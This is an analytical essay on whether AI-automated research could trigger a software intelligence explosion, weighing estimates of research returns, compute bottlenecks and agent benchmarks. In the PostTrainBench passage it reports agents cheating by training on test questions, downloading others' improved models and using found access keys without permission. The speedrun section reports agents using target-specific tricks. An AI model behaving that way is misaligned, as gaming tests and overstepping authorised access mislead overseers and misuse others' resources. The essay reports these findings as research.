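An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects the main estimates for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given result in the main training run fell about threefold each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold on updated data. Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues estimated sixfold with their main method and 20-fold with an alternative, and Scher estimated 16-fold. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also found threefold, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold. The essay's author, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses tenfold a year once post-training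 is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

The intervals are so wide because the estimates require each model's release date, capability score and training compute, but companies often keep training compute secret, and most capability tests become too easy within a few years. One common approach is to pick a capability level and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, but few models sit at any one level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

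The alternative is a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time, which uses more of the data but adds assumptions. One such model relied on the assumption that all companies have equally good software at any moment, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

Faster software progress raises *r* if the estimate of research effort stays the same. The essay's interval runs from a twofold gain each year, which is one doubling, to a 50-fold gain, which is about 5.6 doublings, so the interval alone allows *r* to vary almost sixfold. Existing estimates of *r* for language models use the threefold figure. Replacing it with tenfold would, by simple division, multiply *r* by about 2.1. The essay's "several-fold" seems too high. But developers sometimes tune models to do well on the tests, which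 makes measured progress faster than real progress. Correcting for this would lower *r*.

### Gains that depend on scale

A faster growth rate supports a higher *r* only if research produced the gains. Some of the gains may instead have come from larger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with old and new methods. They compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with a modern version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. According to the Epoch AI essay, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

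The transformer's advantage therefore grew about fourfold just because researchers used the same method with more compute. Someone who measured efficiency only in the largest runs of each period would count that growth as two doublings of software efficiency. Between those two sizes, the advantage grew roughly with the 0.4 power of compute. If that held at all sizes, a fourfold yearly increase in training compute, about the historical trend, would by itself raise measured efficiency about 1.8-fold a year.

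The study's results imply a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, when extended to runs of 10^23 operations. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little, and their benefits did not grow with scale.

Old methods have become more valuable every year as training runs grew, and standard estimates of *r* credit those gains to research effort. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed, so those gains would stop, though researchers could still find new methods. This lowers *r* for such an explosion, possibly to well below 1.

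It is hard to say how large the correction should be. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend across another factor of 100,000 in compute. They did not cover post-training, and the study's estimate for better data came from earlier literature. AI researchers might also find methods that bring large gains at a fixed scale. The essay's author doubts that this is easy, since people would probably have found such methods already if it were. He now thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he does not rule it out.

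### Better training data

Scale is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have had a million-fold software advantage. The Epoch AI essay finds this hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are. It also notes that capability rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

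According to the essay, the best argument for data comes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their data, choose the mixture carefully and use other models to generate examples aimed at particular skills. They also spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments.

Training a model on another model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and needed only 3% as much training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and this omission makes software progress look faster than it was. Correcting for it lowers the estimate of *r*. But it can't fully explain the fast progress that studies measure, because some of them try to exclude such models and still find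 very fast progress.

The effect of data on *r* is otherwise ambiguous. Author counts miss most of the people who write and check training data, because they don't publish papers. If their numbers grew faster than the number of authors, research effort grew faster than the estimates assume, and the estimated *r* is too high. But data work may need less additional compute than other kinds of progress. If AI systems can build better practice problems and filter data without human help, returns to that work could hold up even with a fixed stock of chips.

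### Whether the count of researchers is right

The weakness of author counts isn't limited to data work. A count that always misses half of the researchers still gives the right *r*, because *r* depends on how fast the workforce grows, not on its size. The estimate is wrong if the number of missing researchers grows at a different rate from the number counted. In the six-year example, *r* would be 1 instead of 1.5 if the true workforce had doubled every year instead of every 18 months, and 2 if it had doubled every two years.

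A research field has no obvious boundary. Language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people who made the progress possible. Adding all computer vision researchers would include many whose work had nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues conclude that the error could go in either direction. Secrecy probably pushes estimates of *r* up, since companies have hired rapidly and publish only part of their staff's work.

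The Stockfish data avoid the problem of boundaries, but tests are an imperfect measure of labour because each one also uses computing power. In AI generally, compute grew alongside the workforce, which again makes the estimate of *r* too high for a loop with fixed chips. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed hardware could lower *r* significantly, but reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments.

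### Whether past returns would carry over to AI researchers

Even a perfect estimate of past returns would cover only research done by humans. Chan and colleagues think more capable AI researchers might add more than the standard equation allows, which would make the effective *r* higher.

Training efficiency may also be a poor guide to inference efficiency, although the two have improved at similar rates in image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that inference efficiency there doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16 months. For language models, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall, and nobody has compared the rest with a measure of the research effort that produced it.

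Returns may also have fallen by the time AI can do all of the research. They must reach zero at the physical limits of the hardware, so Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes early. They also see signs that the limits are far off. By a common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs had used close to 100 times as many by early 2025. If the estimate is roughly right, software could become at least 100 times as efficient before it learned with as little computation as a person does. The comparison does not show how much research each further doubling would take. Most of the historical data also cannot show whether *r* has already begun to fall, because they give only a single average growth rate for each field.

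## Statistical evidence on whether experiment compute limits progress

The historical estimates of *r* come from years in which companies gained researchers and chips together. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the equivalent of millions of researchers would have to test their ideas on a fixed stock of chips. Better planning could get more out of each test for a while. The objection is that progress would then slow again, because later ideas are harder to find and take more testing.

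How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight *a* is the percentage by which the pace would rise today if compute rose by 1%. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is rho, so a lower ρ makes it harder to replace compute with labour.

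If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with *K* fixed at 1 the pace of progress can never exceed *a*^(1/ρ). If *a* is 0.5, that ceiling is 32 times today's pace when ρ is −0.2 and four times when ρ is −0.5. The table shows what the pace would be, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour.

| ρ | Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
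|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those values imply ceilings on AI progress of between about 2 and 100 times its current pace. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which implies a ceiling of five or six times the current pace.

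The ceilings also depend on *a*, and 0.5 is a convenient assumption. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, *a* should equal compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, the ceiling for a ρ of −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 7.6. The ceilings on the pace of progress would also be lower if *Y* measured research effort instead of pace. With a λ of 0.6, 32 times the effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

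### What companies bought as compute became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They put the CES function into Jones's growth equation to work out when software alone could produce explosive growth after full automation.

If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed group of human researchers would eventually cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − *a*, must exceed 1. There is no ceiling in this last case, but if labour's weight is a third, *r* must exceed 3, which is higher than all the central estimates Chan and colleagues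 rely on (1.2 to 1.9).

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. If salaries doubled relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher and spend a larger share of its budget on compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only about 1.4 times as much, and compute's share of the budget would fall. The elasticity is the slope of the line relating compute per researcher to relative prices, with both on logarithmic scales.

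The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Salaries come from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company probably had. They had very little information on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

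Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it. This implies an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, labour could easily replace compute, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu also tried replacing compute, the second input, with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the biggest training runs. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. This is roughly what happened, and the cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries. In the same budget data, companies spent more on these experiments as they became more expensive, as they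 would if nothing else could replace them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

The low estimate is less reliable than its small standard error suggests. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Fixing that ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression mostly tests whether headcount responded to relative prices among companies with the same training compute. A result near zero could mean only that companies expanded their staff and their training runs together whenever they raised money.

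The high estimate has problems too. It stays between 1.5 and 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold in their theory. The difference might matter little at first, since an elasticity of 0.89 and an *a* of 0.5 would allow progress about 300 times as fast as today's.

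Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. In a separate note on that paper, METR (2026) considers possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, inference compute and experiments. METR describes the evidence for each as less than overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs

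The two estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about which experiments are useful. One uses raw compute as the research input, which is right if small tests can show what will work in a large model, because a company can then run many more tests by making each one smaller. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which is right if only tests at that scale are informative.

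More efficient software allows more useful experiments only in the first case. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. But the largest training run also becomes twice as productive, and in the near-frontier version researchers need correspondingly better test models to learn anything about it. In that version, a fixed stock of chips supports the same number of useful experiments however good the software gets.

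Some evidence suggests that small tests can mislead. The essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ideas can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 and became valuable only with much larger models, so a company that tested only small models might have dropped the idea.

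Researchers already predict how large models will perform by training a series of small ones and extrapolating from their results. Chan and colleagues note that such predictions can work from very small models, and that more research might improve them.

A one-time improvement in predicting the results of large runs from small tests would not remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from tests a thousandth the size of its largest run can do a thousand times as many tests. But if that fraction then stays the same, so does the number of tests, and extra researchers eventually run into the same limit. To avoid this, AI systems would have to keep reducing the size of the tests they need relative to the largest run.

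Forethought argues that the near-frontier version implies a slowdown in software progress that did not happen. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck. The research workforce grew quickly over the same decade and may have made up for the missing experiments. Some of the measured software progress also came from using older innovations at larger scale, which would have hidden a slowdown in new ones.

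### Arguments for a higher ceiling

Forethought doubts that elasticities from other industries are a good guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

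Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. One explanation is that companies need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. This takes years in manufacturing, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. It gives an extreme example, credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which enough AI researchers work through a neural network's calculations in their heads. Labour can therefore in principle replace experiment compute completely, though nobody would do this in practice because AI researchers themselves run on chips.

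Forethought bases its estimate mainly on the argument that low ceilings are implausible. With unlimited superhuman labour, a company could design each test better, stop failing runs early and optimise every part of its software. A washing machine factory could not make comparable gains. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But this is close to assuming the answer, because the formula was supposed to predict the ceiling. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling.

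Even within that range, the value of ρ makes a large difference to the speed of progress. Forethought describes the differences as small in the early stages, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. But at 1,000 times, progress would be 10 times as fast with a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast with a ρ of 0.

Forethought also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as improving the tools around a model or having models produce training data for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect some of these routes to run out. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code now uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code would run twice as fast, and no further gain would be possible. Improvements elsewhere would still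 have to come from slower, more expensive research, so progress could speed up only temporarily.

### How well the formula fits the history of AI

The compute available to each AI researcher has grown enormously since the early 2010s. If labour and compute were strong complements, researchers should by now have more compute than they can use, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Instead, that share has grown. This counts against applying the simple formula with a low ρ, and it also underlies Whitfill and Wu's high estimate.

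Someone who thinks compute is a bottleneck can again count near-frontier experiments instead of total compute. Because training runs grew, companies had to buy much more compute just to keep the number of these experiments from falling. On this measure, the history is consistent with a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor.

This reply works less well against a thought experiment. If OpenAI's staff thought at a tenth of normal speed and were all about as good as its median technical employee today, the company would presumably make much slower progress with the same chips. If better and faster researchers make so much difference up to the present level, it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped making a difference just above it.

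One reply is that the coincidence may be real. Researchers at leading companies say they want more compute, which suggests that compute already limits them, whereas the slow-thinking staff could not write code fast enough to use their chips. But that implies that more chips would be almost useless to the slow company, which seems wrong because it could at least run an automatic search over thousands of model designs. The CES formula probably exaggerates how abruptly either input stops mattering, so its ceilings are better treated as rough indications than as limits.

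The forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI essay, which predicts strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress of the same size in a year.

### How companies divide their compute

A company short of experiment compute could take some from its other activities. How much this would help depends on how it divides its compute now, and companies rarely publish that.

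The best figures separate compute spending on final training runs from spending on all other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final training runs of its released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent.

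Besides experiments, the rest includes generating training data and training models that the companies never released. The percentages measure spending rather than computation. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final training runs do. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, without which it would be about 12%.

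Whitfill and Wu's estimates assume that research compute is a third of training compute, but by Denain and Wu's count it was about nine times training compute at OpenAI. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The estimated elasticities would change only if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, and no company has published figures over time.

A company could gain only a little research compute by cutting its final training runs. If OpenAI had cancelled all of them in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for other research. Taking compute from customers would free up more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on running models for its customers. Moving all the customer compute to research would have raised Anthropic's research compute by about two thirds, but the company would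 have lost nearly all its revenue.

Buying more chips has a larger effect. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With compute growing that fast, a real acceleration might never depend on a fixed stock of chips for long. But running AI researchers would use part of the new supply. Tadepalli leaves to future research how a company should divide compute among its different uses.

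### Experiments that could settle the question

Past spending shows what companies chose to buy, but not what their researchers would have achieved with less compute. A company could test this directly by giving similar teams the same problem and the same amount of time, assigning their compute budgets at random, and comparing the improvements they found. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials to estimate the elasticity.

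The CES formula gives an idea of what such a trial could detect. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and one group gets a tenth of the usual compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, its progress would be about 46% of normal. With a ρ of −0.2 it would be 28%, and with a ρ of −0.5 it would be 23%. The trial might therefore show whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements, but it would need very precise measurements to tell a ceiling of 32 (ρ = −0.2) from a ceiling of 4 (ρ = −0.5). Larger cuts in compute would separate the two more clearly. A trial could also vary the number of AI agents, which would better resemble the situation after full automation.

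Another kind of experiment would test a set of possible improvements at several model sizes and check how often the ones that work best in small models also work best in large ones. If the best improvements at a thousandth of full size are usually also the best at full size, near-frontier experiments are not essential. Researchers outside the leading companies can do only part of this, because checking the predictions at the frontier requires a frontier-sized training run.

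Company records may already contain part of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in different areas of research, and how this has changed over time. Such data would at least replace the one-third assumption.

### The time that training takes

Even a company with enough chips for its experiments would have to wait for large training runs to finish. If software progress were ten times faster than today, software would advance as much during a three-month run as it now does in two and a half years, so a model would be long out of date when its training ended.

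Companies would presumably respond with shorter runs. If software became four times as efficient, a company could use the whole gain to train a model in about three weeks instead of three months, but the model would be no better. It could also halve the training time and put the rest of the gain into capability. Either way, shortening the run leaves less of the software progress for improving the next model.

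Improving an existing model avoids this trade-off, at least for a time. Epoch AI's essay cites a 2023 estimate that individual improvements made after the main training run usually had the same benefit as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. It also cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on tests of science and mathematics. These estimates do not show how many such improvements remain, or whether a new one would help as much in a model that already has the others.

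Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes of this kind would hold back automated research. Companies could provide some evidence by publishing how long each stage of development takes and how much of the improvement between models came without a new main training run.

### Data and slow feedback

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. People can write training examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones once models are better than them at the task.

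One reply is that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of language models that supports this and implies that data need not become a bottleneck. But the evidence is pretty weak, according to the Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on that analysis. Small changes to the statistical method sometimes gave the opposite result, that most of the gain came from better use of a model's size.

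In fields such as mathematics and programming, AI systems can overcome a shortage of training data by generating their own, but this requires compute because they have to make many attempts and check each one. Generating data competes with experiments for the same chips, and Denain and Wu already include it in their measure of R&D compute.

AI research is less likely to be limited by data, since an AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improved. Data could still limit progress in fields that must wait for laboratory results, such as biology, even while AI systems kept improving quickly at AI research.

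## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

In a controlled test, researchers give an AI system a research problem and a known budget, then compare its result with what people achieved on the same problem. These tests help estimate the share of research that AI can take over and the cost of an improvement made by AI. They can't measure *r* for a whole company, because *r* depends on how thousands of results from many projects add up over years.

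### Developer trials and time horizons

In METR's 2025 randomised trial, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The tools have changed so much since then that the figure is mostly of historical interest, though METR (2026) still cites the trial as evidence that people can do worse with AI than alone. METR now considers the effect very difficult to measure accurately. A trial needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and those who gain most from it may refuse. In METR's later work, people reported that AI roughly doubled their productivity, but METR advises a great deal of caution about these self-reports.

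METR's time horizons measure what AI can do alone. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives 50% time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

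The curve can locate that point only if the model fails a fair number of the tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that human contractors needed eight hours or less for most of the tasks behind the original horizons. METR has added longer tasks, but it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. For stronger models, the result would depend mainly on the few tasks they still fail.

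Critics also doubt that success on these tasks carries over to real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks unrealistic and points out that the horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. METR's *Notes* warn that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated checks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. It is less clear how models compare with people on open-ended problems once the easy improvements have been made.

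### The NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such problems called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget below which an AI agent makes more progress than a person, and above which it makes less.

METR tested AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR (2026) had earlier noted that four of the recent records came from AI agents. The contest resembles the main training of much larger models, and the Muon optimizer, which contestants invented for it, is now widely used. But the contest's model is tiny by current standards.

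METR interviewed two of the most active contestants to find out how much human work progress took. The contestants estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, then scaled up the model's estimates because they were lower than the contestants'. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

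The records probably took more time than METR counted. It left out about 500 additional hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported spending directly on a record.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover their own running costs and their experiments. Every model started from record 78, which people and a few AI agents had already optimised heavily, and worked for up to five days. METR re-ran the solutions afterwards to separate real gains from chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table shows the two strongest models' horizons under three assumptions about what it costs people to achieve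 a 1% gain.

| Model | Real gain in speed | Share of the gain the contest's maintainer would accept | Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | Horizon at $2,500 per 1% | Horizon at $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | about 60% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | about 50% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At METR's central estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%, well over twice Opus 4.8's gain. If people instead needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would still have been more cost-effective than they were when its budget ran out. The uncertainty about human effort therefore matters more than the difference between the two models.

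An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 may not produce ten times the gain if a company runs it ten times. According to METR, the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, further runs add little. This suggests that running millions of copies would not help much, at least with the models METR tested. If a future agent beat a person on a small budget and its returns fell no faster than the person's, it would stay ahead on larger budgets too. METR notes that if this held across frontier research, AI R&D would count as automated under many definitions.

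The maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to use, but found most of them unoriginal. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings. Its best idea was a faster way to load training data, which it found by studying where the time went. Both models also proposed tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model being trained first reached it.

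Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human figure leaves out computing costs, but both contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said ideas were the bottleneck. METR blames its own inefficient set-up for much of the agents' spending and expects a better one to produce the same gains for less money, but not much larger gains. Still, AI agents that did research this way would use up the capacity of a fixed stock of chips much faster than the same number of people.

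The speedrun also shows why *r* can't be estimated from a single contest. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the human work behind each 1% gain hardly changed. Taken literally, this means ideas were not getting harder to find, which would make *r* extremely high. But METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In the contest's first months, a 1% gain cost only about $200 because contestants borrowed known techniques. When they had to invent their own, the cost rose more than tenfold. The low early figure leaves out the research that had produced those techniques elsewhere, which an estimate for the whole field would have to include.

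The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR's study did not cover Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also lists a more favourable result from the same contest. The AI company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline after a large automated search. A search that large could be faster than people and still cost more, so this result need not contradict METR's.

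### Easier starting points

Anthropic's own test gives a much more dramatic result. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

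At METR's rate, four to eight hours of work improves the speedrun by 0.25% to 0.5%. Anthropic's code must have far more left to fix, since a person can quadruple its speed in the same time. The 52-fold and 1.5% results are therefore compatible. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research, which seems fair on speed. But the human benchmark covers only about a day's work, so it does not show how far an expert would get in a month.

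*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to a real stage of development. Each agent received a small language model that had been through only its main training, and had to improve the model's performance on a given test. The agent had ten hours, one graphics chip and internet access, but no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues repeated this for four models and seven tests, and compared the results with the versions that the models' developers had released after their own further training.

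Without further training, the original models scored 7.5% on a weighted average of the tests. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the developers' versions scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The original models scored 18.1% with no further training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

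Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's own system, which gives a weaker model, GLM-5.2, a library of over 300 research papers and a fixed routine for experiments, scored 39.0%.

The average covers large differences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's models scored 94% at calling software functions, where the developers' versions scored 85%. In creative writing they scored 26% against 70%, and in competition mathematics 7.5% against 29%. The developers had the advantage of thousands of hours of chip time, but they were building general assistants, while each agent had the advantage of being able to train for a single test.

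Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that somebody else had already improved, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect rule violations, and gave each run it flagged the original model's score.

*TrainExplorer* also measured how often agents changed their approach. GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, a general-purpose tool for running agents, switched to a different training strategy in only 9.5% of steps. With the same underlying model, the new system raised that share to 37.5% and improved the score by 7.3 points. So part of the weakness was in how the agent organised its work, which developers can fix without a better model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice tasks for training the agents. Future scores may therefore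 rise faster than general research ability.

### Research without a ready-made score

In all these tests, people chose the problem and decided what would count as progress, which is much of a researcher's job. People also chose the question and wrote the scoring rules in Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research.

AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three by a system called AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Such results are limited evidence that AI can do research, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

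Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had an author of each grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to models that make predictions from tables. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. They could search the web but could not find the answers there.

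Both papers clearly failed. On a scale of one to six, the personas paper got a two and the other a one. But the agents did all the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and carried out hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

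The agents began well, with ideas that resembled the human authors' early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

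AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not return to the larger problem. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better research agents, but since both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

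The agents also misjudged their resources. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose. It did find a realistic dataset, which the earlier agent had used only in its last experiments, but its paper had many of the same faults.

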